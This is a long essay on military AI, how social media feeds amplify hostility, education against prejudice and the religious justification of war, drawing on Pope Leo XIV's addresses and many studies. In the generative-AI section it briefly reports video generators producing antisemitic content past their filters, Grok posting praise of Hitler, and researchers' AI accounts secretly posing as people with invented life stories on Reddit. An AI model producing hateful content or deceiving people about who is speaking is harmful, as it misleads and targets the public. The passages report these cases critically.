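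### The case for using AI in war

Supporters of military AI start with the mistakes people make without it. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computers had shown the plane climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was diving towards them. Ronald Arkin argues for machines that feel no fear, and such a machine might have saved everyone on board.

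AI can also help people check targets more carefully. CSIS says that a team of about 20 using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An army could use the time saved to check every target twice. If better guidance also helps drones hit the vehicles their pilots chose, fewer will hit something else.

These are good arguments for what AI could do, but there is little published evidence that it has made war safer for civilians. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for this field, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since. Civilian deaths are a better test. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American use of AI in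 Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. Civilian harm rose, but Washington also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have been the reason.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. His account partly supports the other side, since it implies that armies could build much safer systems if they wanted to. It also means that an army's promises of greater accuracy deserve little trust if it doesn't count its mistakes.

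Arkin's argument also has a limit. A machine feels no hatred, but it will carry out a hateful order faster than soldiers would, and it will not refuse, as some soldiers might.

The hardest objection for supporters of a treaty is that a ban would restrain only the countries that obey it. A government could sell the same drone with and without autonomous targeting, and the only difference might be a software update that inspectors don't see. If Russia ignored a ban that Ukraine obeyed, jamming would stop Ukraine's drones but not Russia's. Recent history gives this objection some support. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

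Supporters of a treaty can reply that imperfect bans still do some good. Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, but most armies have destroyed their stocks, and a general who wants such weapons today would struggle to find a supplier. A treaty could also start with rules that a law-abiding army could follow with little disadvantage, such as limits on how long and over how wide an area a weapon may search for and attack people without supervision. These rules wouldn't stop a government determined to cheat, but they would restrain the larger number that want to obey the law and currently have no agreed limits to follow.

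An army can limit its own use of decision-support software without waiting for its enemies to do the same. It can keep the records and allow the review time that the encyclical calls for, and require a new image of any building before striking it. The delay could be dangerous in a war for survival, but in Iran the United States chose the day the war began, so it had time to look at the school again.

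## Can education counter hatred that spreads online?

Teaching people of different religions together can improve how they treat one another, and well-designed lessons can make teenagers harder to deceive. It is much less certain that either reduces hatred online, because most of the experiments measured behaviour in a classroom or on a football pitch. Leo XIV spoke only about users in his address to the plenary, but the most direct test of online hostility so far changed their feeds instead, which technology companies control.

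### What Leo asked for

Leo XIV called concord a gift from God that people must still cultivate by forming consciences, until respect for others becomes an inner disposition. He thought this patient effort could overcome hatred, resentment and indifference. Crónica Viva's *Papa León XIV pide promover una cultura del encuentro en los jóvenes* (2026) quotes his call for a "culture of encounter" that helps young people communicate responsibly, judge wisely and build bridges across differences at a time when fear and prejudice grow so easily, especially in digital environments.

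According to the English text quoted by Catholic Culture, he also said that education for peace "necessarily includes schooling in dialogue" and will have lasting results only if the whole People of God, meaning all the Church's members, shares responsibility for it. He therefore listed families, parishes, schools and workplaces as places for dialogue. InfoVaticana reports that he wanted dialogue to be part of daily life and not "only a tactic or an instrument".

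Leo's Italian verb for what happens online, *si amplificano*, doesn't specify who or what does the amplifying. He was more specific in his message for the Church's World Communications Day earlier in 2026. According to the Middle East Council of Churches' *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV for the 60th World Day*, he blamed algorithms that sort people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage", and he worried about automated accounts that influence public debate. He named responsibility and cooperation as remedies alongside education. In November he mentioned only education, presumably because it was the plenary's theme. The omission matters because even well-taught teenagers use feeds that other people design.

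The Vatican does not claim to have a finished method. In their joint note of September 2026, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and its two partners titled one section "A Pedagogy of Dialogue to be developed further".

### How a feed amplifies hostility

A platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so its software has to choose an order. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. For each post, the software estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, share it or reply to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top:

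score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a mosque announces an open day, and the software gives a certain user a 10% chance of liking the post and a 0.5% chance of replying. The post scores about 0.12. Someone else posts a sneer about the mosque. The same user has only a 4% chance of liking it but a 3% chance of replying, because people reply to argue. The sneer scores about 0.43, so it ranks well above the invitation.

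The formula could produce this result without anyone at the company wanting it, because it counted an angry reply as much as a grateful one. Twitter also subtracted a lot of points when it expected a user to report a post or ask to see less like it, but this safeguard depended on people using those buttons. X has since changed its system.

Facebook had a similar problem. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company had for a time counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its staff found that posts with many angry faces were more likely to contain false or abusive material, and in 2020 the company stopped counting the angry face.

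Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress for *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). They found that each word referring to the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Smitha Milli and colleagues later compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users with those the users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, against 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, which weakens the defence that platforms only give people what they want.

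The difference between 38% and 46% is real but not enormous. Much of the hostility was already in what people had chosen to follow, so they would still see it if a company switched off its ranking. These studies also concern American political parties, and it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that contempt for Muslims or Jews attracts replies in the same way.

### What generative AI adds

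Image generators have removed most of the skill and time needed to make hateful pictures in large numbers. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, collected 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Muslims in India that 297 accounts had posted on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Users engaged with the posts about 27 million times, and sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most attention. The researchers looked specifically for accounts that post such material, so their figures don't measure what share of anti-Muslim content is made with AI.

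Companies try to block this with filters, with uneven results. In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, gave four video generators a set of antisemitic and extremist requests, and they produced the requested video about 40% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those systems. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, began praising Hitler after its maker changed its instructions. No user had set out to run a hate campaign, and the posts appeared under the platform's own name. The company deleted them and apologised.

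Fake accounts may turn out to matter more than fake pictures. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for several months and posted more than 1,700 comments. Some of the accounts used invented life stories to suit the argument. The researchers later told the forum's moderators, who told its members. The experiment caused an outcry over its ethics when it became public in April 2025, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish. It showed that a handful of people can pose as a crowd, and a teenager who has learned to ask who is speaking will often have no way to find out.

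AI makes hateful material easier to produce and to tailor to a particular town or quarrel, but the internet has always had plenty of it. Readers' attention limits how far it spreads, and feed ranking largely controls that attention, so a post ranked 400th in a feed does little harm, whoever made it.

### Changing the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested what happens when hostile posts move up or down in feeds on X, working without the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design.

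The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a large language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for violence or distrust of the other side. About one post in ten had at least four of these signs and was counted as hostile.

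The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts so far down for one group that they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. Another group saw 23% more than usual. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but the effect had faded by the survey afterwards.

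A change of two degrees out of a hundred is small. The press release in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* says that such shifts would previously have taken at least three years. That is accurate, because American partisans have been cooling towards each other by less than a degree a year, but the comparison makes the change sound large. The range of uncertainty for the calmer feed runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, and nobody checked whether it lasted.

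Still, the intervention took a week, required no effort from participants and deleted no posts. A program that shifted a whole country's feelings by two degrees would probably be worthwhile. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) notes that the team has released the code, so a diocese with a competent programmer could in principle test a version aimed at reducing religious hostility.

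Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more likes and shares than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. The earlier study of 2.7 million posts covered politicians and news outlets, who may attract a more combative audience than ordinary users do, which could explain why its results differed. Alternatively, platforms may mostly be promoting politics, and hostility along with it. The calmer feed also didn't measurably reduce the time people spent on X. If that held up in a larger trial, companies would lose their best commercial reason for leaving their feeds unchanged.

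### Leaving the platform

If social media breeds hatred, people who leave it should become more tolerant. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. Some participants deactivated their Facebook accounts for a week in July 2019 around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when ethnic tensions are high, while others kept using theirs.

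People who left Facebook reported a lower opinion of the other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They also seemed somewhat happier and knew less about the news. The effect on opinions was stronger in places where nearly everyone belongs to the same group. A likely explanation is that Facebook was one of the few ways people there came across anyone else, so without it they heard only from their own side during the anniversary.

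This result shouldn't carry too much weight. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect, although part of the sample showed the same link with how mixed people's offline networks were. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), a far larger American trial, found that staying off one of the platforms for six weeks before the vote barely changed users' hostility to the other party.

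Evidence on violence, rather than opinions, points the other way. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee feeling rose on the Facebook page of the far-right AfD party, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users. This link weakened during local internet or Facebook outages.

These findings can all be true. A hateful post might push a handful of people into arson, and a survey of average users won't pick them up, even though their actions decide whether anyone gets hurt. The average user, meanwhile, may gain a little from seeing that neighbours from another ethnic group also post pictures of their children. If a parish or school wants to promote tolerance, telling young people to stay off social media therefore looks like weak advice, though it may well help them sleep.

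### Chatbots that argue back

AI might also help people give up hateful beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). The researchers then used short conversations with a language model to try to change each person's mind with facts about that particular theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Members of the team later worked with the Anti-Defamation League on antisemitic conspiracy theories. They reported that belief in these also fell, and that people who began with a low opinion of Jews came to think somewhat better of them.

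That is a better result than many human programmes achieve, probably because the model could answer each person's own argument without getting tired or cross. The approach's limits are mostly practical. Participants were paid to take part, whereas a committed antisemite has no reason to start such a conversation, and whoever writes the model's instructions can make it argue the opposite case. Learning that a rumour about Jews is false is also no substitute for meeting a Jewish person, and Leo's idea of encounter requires more than correct information.

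### The contact hypothesis

Behind most interreligious education is an idea that the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). The contact hypothesis holds that people from hostile groups become less prejudiced when they deal with each other personally, provided the conditions are right. Allport named four:

- The two groups have equal status in the situation, whatever their position outside it.
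- They share a goal.
- They have to cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A bishop and an imam who shake hands in front of an audience meet little beyond the last condition. A Catholic family and a Muslim family who run a food bank together every Saturday might meet all four. Researchers think such contact works by correcting false beliefs, making the next meeting less frightening and helping people see things from the other side.

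In *Types of Contact* (2021), the economist Matt Lowe used cricket leagues in India to test the condition about cooperation. He randomly assigned men of different castes to the same team or to opposing teams. Teammates made more friends across caste lines, while playing against men of other castes generally reduced friendly interactions. This suggests that a football match pitting Christians against Muslims could make relations less friendly, even if it is planned as a gesture of peace.

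For decades the main evidence came from Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, who in 2006 combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, so people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. It was about −0.29 in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions and −0.20 elsewhere, so the conditions help but aren't essential. A correlation of −0.21 means contact accounts for about 4% of the differences in prejudice between people. According to the notes to the podcast episode *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, this equals 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a respectable effect for a social programme if contact caused it.

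That "if" is a serious problem because most of the 515 studies asked people how much contact they had and how they felt, and prejudiced people avoid contact in the first place. Experiments solve this by assigning people at random. But when Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 of them in 2021, they found that most tested brief, light interventions, and they saw signs that journals publish successes more readily than failures. In an earlier review of contact alone, Paluck and two colleagues found only 27 randomised trials that measured the outcome at least a day later.

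### Mixed classes in Kaduna

Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, is a harder test than an American campus. A river divides the city, with Muslims mostly to the north and Christians to the south, and riots over Islamic law in February 2000 killed at least 1,295 people by the government's count. For *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) chose 849 men aged 18 to 25 at random from the city's poorest riot-prone neighbourhoods, rather than asking for volunteers, who tend to be more tolerant.

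The researchers offered 549 of the men a free computer course, four hours a week for sixteen weeks, and used the other 300 as a comparison group. A third of the students were in classes of their own religion and the rest were in mixed classes, where some had a partner of the other faith. Partners shared a laptop and worked together on projects such as flyers and football rankings. Nobody mentioned peace or prejudice, and neither students nor teachers knew the study's purpose, so students had no reason to give polite answers at the end.

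Most students said they had got to know their partner "very well", and 92% had been in touch since the course ended. Yet when the researchers asked about a month later whether words like "fanatical" or "honest" described people of the other religion, the students' answers were no more favourable. Mixed classes and mixed pairs made no difference to any of the three measures of prejudice. The study was large enough to detect an effect of the size that Pettigrew and Tropp had found, so it is unlikely to have missed one by chance.

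In two games, however, men from the mixed classes discriminated significantly less against the other religion than men from the single-religion classes. In one, each man divided 100 naira (about 50 US cents) with another participant whose first name revealed his religion. In the other, he could earn 10 naira for each of the other man's 50-naira notes he destroyed. The second game imitates a riot, in which someone gains a little by making a neighbour lose a lot, and players destroyed money in two thirds of the rounds.

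Men from the mixed classes discriminated only slightly less than men who took no course. Most of the gap between the mixed and single-religion classes arose because men in the single-religion classes discriminated more than those who took no course. Scacco and Warren conclude that spending time bonding with one's own group can make discrimination worse, and that a mixed programme may help partly by taking up that time.

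This matters for Leo's list of places for dialogue, because a parish is by definition a single-religion setting and most families are too. The Kaduna course taught computer skills for sixteen weeks, not *Nostra aetate*, and a good priest may well teach a youth group to respect Muslims. But if the group only talks about Muslims and never does anything with them, the Kaduna results give some reason to fear that the friendships formed among its members will matter more than the lesson.

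### Mixed football teams in Iraq

The political scientist Salma Mousa ran a similar test among Christians in northern Iraq whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes (*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, 2020). She organised two-month soccer leagues for 51 amateur Christian teams of about nine regular players each. She added players to every team, choosing at random which teams received Muslims and which received more Christians.

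Mousa mostly recorded what the Christian players did, which is harder to fake than an opinion. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the following season and to be training with Muslims six months later.

The effect did not extend beyond football, though. The same players were not noticeably more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general showed no consistent change. Some of this may have been caution, since Mosul had recently been the Islamic State's capital in Iraq.

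### What schools can do

Young men in riot zones may be too old for peace education to work. Sule Alan and colleagues tested a programme for children in Turkish elementary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees (*Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, 2021). Teachers used stories and exercises to help pupils practise seeing a situation as someone else does. Pupils were less violent towards each other than in schools that hadn't yet started the programme, and more friendships formed between Turkish and Syrian children. The children also shared more with anonymous pupils from other schools, so in this trial the benefit extended to strangers. This is the most encouraging of these trials for peace education, but most of the children on both sides were Muslims, so it doesn't show that the method works across religions.

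Simply putting children from different groups in the same classroom seems to do less. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* is more cautious than its title suggests. It reports that sitting next to Roma classmates did not appear to make Hungarian children discriminate less. It adds that most successful experiments involved unusually close contact, such as sharing a dormitory, which no government could arrange for everybody.

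Leo also wanted young people to judge wisely what they see. A trial in the Indian state of Bihar suggests that schools can teach this. Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues randomly assigned more than 13,000 students in 583 villages to lessons on misinformation or to English classes. The misinformation lessons took several sessions over some months. Students who took them got better at telling true reports from false ones and were still better four months later. Badrinathan had earlier tried a single hour of training with adults, which failed, so the extra time probably mattered. Most of the material was about health, where a teacher can say that a cure doesn't work without accusing anyone's community. A false story about a Muslim mob is harder to correct in class, since some parents will believe it.

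Responsible communication can be taught more directly. In one of the few trials to measure hateful posting itself, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues identified 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages, and replied to some of them from accounts that looked like ordinary people's (*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, 2021). Users who were asked to think about how their message would hurt its targets were somewhat more likely to delete it, and posted slightly fewer such messages over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. The effects of the empathy replies were small, but any confirmation class could learn to write one in an afternoon.

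### From a classroom to a war

Kindness to a laptop partner doesn't prevent organised violence, and hardly any of this research tries to measure effects on it. One practical reason for the gap is that riots are rare, so a researcher would have to randomise dozens of whole towns and then wait years to see which ones had riots.

In *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (2023), Grady, Wolfe and colleagues tested contact between farmers and herders in Nigerian communities where the two groups were killing each other over land. They looked for effects on the wider population as well as on participants, using surveys, a behavioural game and observation of who mixed with whom at markets and social events. Trust and contact between the groups increased, and people felt safer. That doesn't show that they were safer, but feeling safer affects whether a farmer takes a gun to the field.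 The participants also worked on practical problems that both groups cared about, which fits Allport's conditions better than a discussion evening does.

The best-known evidence on riots themselves is older and not experimental. Ashutosh Varshney compared Indian cities in the 1990s and found less violence where Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, trade unions and clubs. In large cities, friendly relations between neighbours were not enough. The associations gave people on both sides a reason to want calm and someone to call when a rumour started. Mixed associations may also form more easily in peaceful cities. Still, a town needs a way to stop rumours when a fake video of a burning church reaches ten thousand phones in an hour.

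None of this helps much when a government chooses to start a war, as in Iran in February. Over decades, education might produce voters who resist such a choice, but no trial has lasted long enough to test this. Education has a better chance against communal violence, because ordinary people do much of the killing and could refuse.

Of the four places Leo listed, workplaces probably come closest to Allport's conditions, because colleagues share a goal and an employer can insist on fair treatment. In a factory in West Bengal, the economist Arkadev Ghosh found that Hindus thought better of Muslims after some months in mixed teams whose members depended on one another. Bishops could try something similar in schools. They run a great many, and in countries such as India, Pakistan and Lebanon many of the pupils aren't Catholic. A bishop there could have Christian and Muslim pupils share desks and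 projects for a whole year, and compare what they post about each other with what pupils at similar schools post. This would cost less than an international conference, and it would test whether contact in person affects hatred online, which the trials in Kaduna and Iraq did not measure.

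## How is religion used to justify war, and what can religious leaders do about it?

Leaders can justify a war by presenting it as God's cause, promising fighters a reward after death and treating compromise as betrayal. Research on civil wars suggests that peace is harder to negotiate when the dispute involves religious demands, but not when the two sides merely differ in religion. Religious leaders can refuse to bless a war, and a few have helped end one. But the clergy who gather to condemn holy war are rarely the ones preaching it, and governments don't have to listen to them.

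### What Leo XIV objects to

In his address to the plenary, Leo XIV listed the manipulation of religion for political ends alongside armed conflict and weakening trust in cooperation between nations. He gave no examples. He responded with two short quotations from *Magnifica humanitas*: an appeal to meet, talk and negotiate (222) and a statement that the great spiritual paths have a message of peace at their heart (223).

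Both paragraphs go further than the lines he quoted. In the Vatican's English text, Leo uses the first to ask people who govern to stop dividing the world into the good and the evil, and writes in the second that "to fight in the name of religion means attacking religion itself". In paragraph 202, he also describes how people build a shared identity against an enemy, with each side seeing itself as a victim entitled to retribution. He doesn't mention religion there, but preachers can build such an identity at least as well as politicians can.

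Pope Leo XIV has often criticized the use of religion for political and military ends. In his peace message for 2026, he wrote that it was increasingly common to drag the language of faith into political battles and to bless nationalism. He called this a form of blasphemy but named no leaders, according to L'Orient Today's *Pope Leo decries leaders who invoke religion for violence and nationalism* (2025). In May 2026 he asked Muslim leaders from Senegal to join him in rejecting any use of God's name for military, economic or political gain, as Castellano Lubov (2026) reported for Vatican News.

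Clergy have often taken the lead in using religion to justify war, so "manipulation" is a slightly misleading word for this. It suggests that politicians misuse a religion that clergy would otherwise keep peaceful. Pope Urban II launched the First Crusade in 1095 and offered those who went remission of the penance they owed for their sins. When Leo says that no war is holy, he is making a claim about what God wants. It would be false as a description of what religions, including his own, have taught.

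### How a war becomes sacred

Suppose two countries both claim a border province. They disagree over land, taxes and where soldiers are stationed, and a mediator could propose a compromise on any of these.

In a war over territory, a leader on one side may declare that God gave his people the land, or that the enemy serves Satan. Soldiers who were risking their lives for a border are then asked to risk them for God. If clergy add that the dead go straight to heaven, the government can offer soldiers a reward that costs it no money and that nobody can verify.

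Claiming that God gave a people their land makes later negotiations harder, because believers can then see a otherwise reasonable division of the territory as a sin. Even if the leader who made the claim does not believe it, a rival can accuse him of selling holy ground if he signs a compromise. The political scientist Monica Toft calls a related process religious outbidding, in which leaders who fear losing power compete to look more devout than their rivals.

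In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals involving such compromises to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Some participants regarded what their side would give up as sacred. Adding money to the deal made them angrier and more supportive of violence, presumably because it looked like a bribe. They opposed the deal less when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even though this brought them no material benefit.

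The researchers measured opinions about hypothetical deals, and people might respond differently to a real one. Sacred values also don't have to be religious, since a secular nationalist can feel the same way about a flag or a battlefield. But the result helps explain why negotiators tend to fail when they treat a holy place as expensive real estate.

### The Russian Church and Ukraine

Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has supported the invasion of Ukraine from the start. In a sermon in September 2022, days after Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation, he said that a soldier who dies doing his duty makes a sacrifice that washes away all his sins.

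In March 2024 the World Russian People's Council, which Kirill heads, went further and issued a declaration calling the invasion a "holy war" in which Russia protects the world from a West that has fallen into Satanism. It also called for all of Ukraine to come under Russia's exclusive influence. If that aim is treated as God's will, Russian diplomats would seem to have little they could offer Kyiv in negotiations.

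Kirill defended himself in a March 2022 letter to the World Council of Churches by saying that the conflict began with the West, which had expanded NATO towards Russia and tried to turn Ukrainians and Russians into enemies. This is a political argument that does not depend on religion. In May 2023, he told a council delegation in Moscow that his talk of holy war referred to a metaphysical struggle, not the fighting in Ukraine. The council replied in April 2024 that it could not reconcile this with the new declaration. His explanation is hard to believe because the declaration applies the phrase to the "special military operation" by name.

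Kirill's Church has also punished dissent. When Ioann Koval, a Moscow priest, had to read a prayer Kirill had ordered for Russia's victory, he replaced "victory" with "peace". A church court defrocked him in 2023.

In August 2024 Ukraine passed a law that lets courts ban religious organisations tied to the Russian Church. The government says it is protecting the country from an arm of the invader, and Kirill's sermons make that concern easy to understand. Pope Francis objected that nobody should abolish a Christian church, directly or indirectly.

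### The war with Iran

Both sides used religious language in the war that began in February 2026. At a Pentagon worship service in March, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, prayed for overwhelming violence against people who "deserve no mercy". A few days later, Pope Leo said in his Palm Sunday sermon that no one can use Jesus to justify war. In the sermon, which did not name Hegseth, he also quoted the prophet Isaiah saying that God refuses the prayers of people whose hands are full of blood.

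When asked about the sermon, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said there was nothing wrong with leaders calling on Americans to pray for their troops. She was right, and chaplains of most religions do the same. But Hegseth's prayer was incompatible with mercy for the enemy, unlike a prayer for soldiers to come home safely.

In *Pope Leo's appeal to the silent majority that chooses peace*, published in April, Tornielli (2026) attacked people who presume to "enlist" God on their side and justify the killing of innocents. He wrote as the Vatican's editorial director, so the piece is a fair guide to Vatican thinking, though he didn't name the people he was criticizing.

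Iranian clergy had prepared their own religious case. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Grand Ayatollah Naser Makarem Shirazi ruled that anyone who threatened the country's supreme leader was an enemy of God. He added that a Muslim who suffered loss in opposing such people would receive the reward of a fighter in God's path. His defenders could say he was responding to real threats, because Israeli and American leaders had spoken publicly about killing the supreme leader. Both Hegseth and Makarem Shirazi placed their opponents outside the protection of ordinary moral limits, although only the ayatollah was issuing a religious ruling.

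### Gaza

Hamas went furthest in claiming land on religious grounds. In its 1988 charter, it declared all of Palestine an Islamic endowment until the Day of Judgment, said that no one may give up any part of it, and rejected peace conferences as a waste of time. In a 2017 document, it said that its quarrel was with Zionism, not with Jews over their religion. It also accepted a Palestinian state on the 1967 lines as a formula for national consensus, but did not renounce its claim to the rest of the land.

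In October 2023, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the country to remember what Amalek had done to it. Amalek is a people who attack the Israelites in the Bible, and in one passage God orders King Saul to kill them all, including children. South Africa cited the remark when it accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. Netanyahu's office called that reading absurd and pointed out that the same verse appears at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, as a call to remember. This is a serious defence of the verse, but displaying it at a memorial is different from using it to give soldiers reasons for an invasion.

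### Does religion make wars harder to end?

The Swedish political scientist Isak Svensson distinguished between whether the two sides in a war belong to different religions and whether at least one of them wants something religious, such as a state under Islamic law. People often confuse the two when they talk about religious war. His *Fighting with Faith* (2007) examined pairs of governments and rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2003 to see which reached a negotiated settlement.

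Opposing sides were less likely to settle when either had made explicit religious demands. Whether they belonged to different religions made no clear difference. Svensson argues that religious demands hinder settlement because people see them as indivisible, so bargaining over them seems pointless or wrong.

Svensson's result suggests that the harder task often lies within a single religion, where believers have to persuade other believers that God does not demand a particular territory or constitution. Interreligious dialogue that helps Christians and Muslims understand each other would address the problem more directly if religious difference were the cause.

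Svensson and Desirée Nilsson later built a larger dataset, covering 1975 to 2015, and used it to study whether wars start again after they stop. In *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (2021), they found that conflicts in which rebels made Islamist demands were more likely to recur than others. They partly attributed this to the rebels' links across borders, which make it hard for a government to know how strong its enemy is or who might join it next.

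None of this proves that the religious demand itself prevents peace. A group that never meant to compromise may choose religious language because it sounds absolute. Many governments also refuse on principle to talk to jihadists, which rules out a negotiated agreement.

Religious demands can change, too, even when they seem indivisible. In the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front fought for decades against a mostly Catholic state. In 2014 it signed a peace agreement, giving up its demand for independence in return for a self-governing Muslim region where Islamic law would apply only to Muslims.

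Clergy have the authority to reinterpret sacred claims, so they can sometimes do what negotiators can't. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 1967, its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left Muslim authorities to run the site day to day. Israel's chief rabbis ruled that Jews must not enter it, for reasons of ritual purity. Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over holy places, treats this as a case where a religious ruling made a political arrangement easier to keep. However, the rabbis were applying an old rule, and its effect has weakened as more religious Jews ignore it.

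### The Abu Dhabi document

Francis and Ahmed el-Tayeb signed the *Document on Human Fraternity* in Abu Dhabi on 4 February 2019. They declared that religions must never incite war, and blamed religious violence on political manipulation and on wrong interpretations by religious groups. This explanation is better than blaming manipulation alone, because it also accounts for clergy who are sincere but mistaken. They also wrote that God "has no need to be defended by anyone", which undermines the premise of a holy war.

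The Grand Imam's signature mattered more than the wording because he leads Al-Azhar, one of the most respected centres of Sunni learning, whereas jihadists have no reason to care what a pope thinks of jihad. The two men promised to take the text to governments and asked schools and universities to study it. In 2020 the UN General Assembly made 4 February the International Day of Human Fraternity.

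A government can sponsor a declaration on fraternity, and improve its reputation by doing so, without changing its foreign policy. The United Arab Emirates hosted the ceremony while its forces were fighting in Yemen, and it has since faced accusations of arming one side in Sudan's civil war, which it denies.

### Assisi, October 2026

Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay community founded by students in Rome in 1968, has organised yearly meetings of religious leaders since John Paul II's gathering at Assisi. The 2026 meeting was held in Assisi again, from 25 to 27 October. Kathpress' *Papst verkündet neuen Friedensappell der Weltreligionen in Assisi* reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 380 religious, cultural and political figures from 53 countries, and that Leo would proclaim a new peace appeal with 80 religious representatives.

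Leo XIV addressed the participants by video, saying he would very much have liked to be with them and thanking Sant'Egidio and the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue for continuing the work. He told them, "There is no such thing as a holy war: only peace is holy," and described the "spirit of Assisi" as rejecting religious justifications for war, being willing to mediate, and combining contemplation with action.

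The leaders present agreed. *After Assisi, a Call to Turn Interfaith Dialogue Into Action* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that they declared "No war is holy" in their appeal and asked governments to move money from weapons to water, food, education, work and healthcare. Famiglia Cristiana's *Assisi. Le religioni* also lists ending the use of religion to justify conflict among the meeting's main demands.

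Alberto Aprea, who leads the Italian branch of the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, wanted more than an appeal. He proposed that religious groups, universities and civil society organisations start at least one joint project in peace education before the next meeting, in Genoa in September 2027, and that young people help design it from the beginning. According to Asagiri, the meeting did not formally adopt the proposal. That's a pity, because it was modest and anyone could check in Genoa whether a project had started.

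### How Sant'Egidio helped to end a war

Sant'Egidio has a better claim to be taken seriously about war than most conference organisers because of its work in Mozambique. Frelimo, which began in 1962 as a nationalist liberation movement, ruled the country after independence in 1975. It adopted Marxism-Leninism and nationalised church schools and hospitals. From 1977 it fought Renamo, a rebel movement armed first by Rhodesia and then by South Africa. About a million people died, many of them from hunger.

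The mediation grew out of contacts unrelated to peace talks. Jaime Gonçalves, a Mozambican priest, had got to know the community while studying in Rome. After he became archbishop of Beira, its members helped him raise the Church's difficulties with Frelimo through Italian communists, whom the party trusted. They also sent food and medicine. By the late 1980s the government knew that they had been useful and had asked for little in return.

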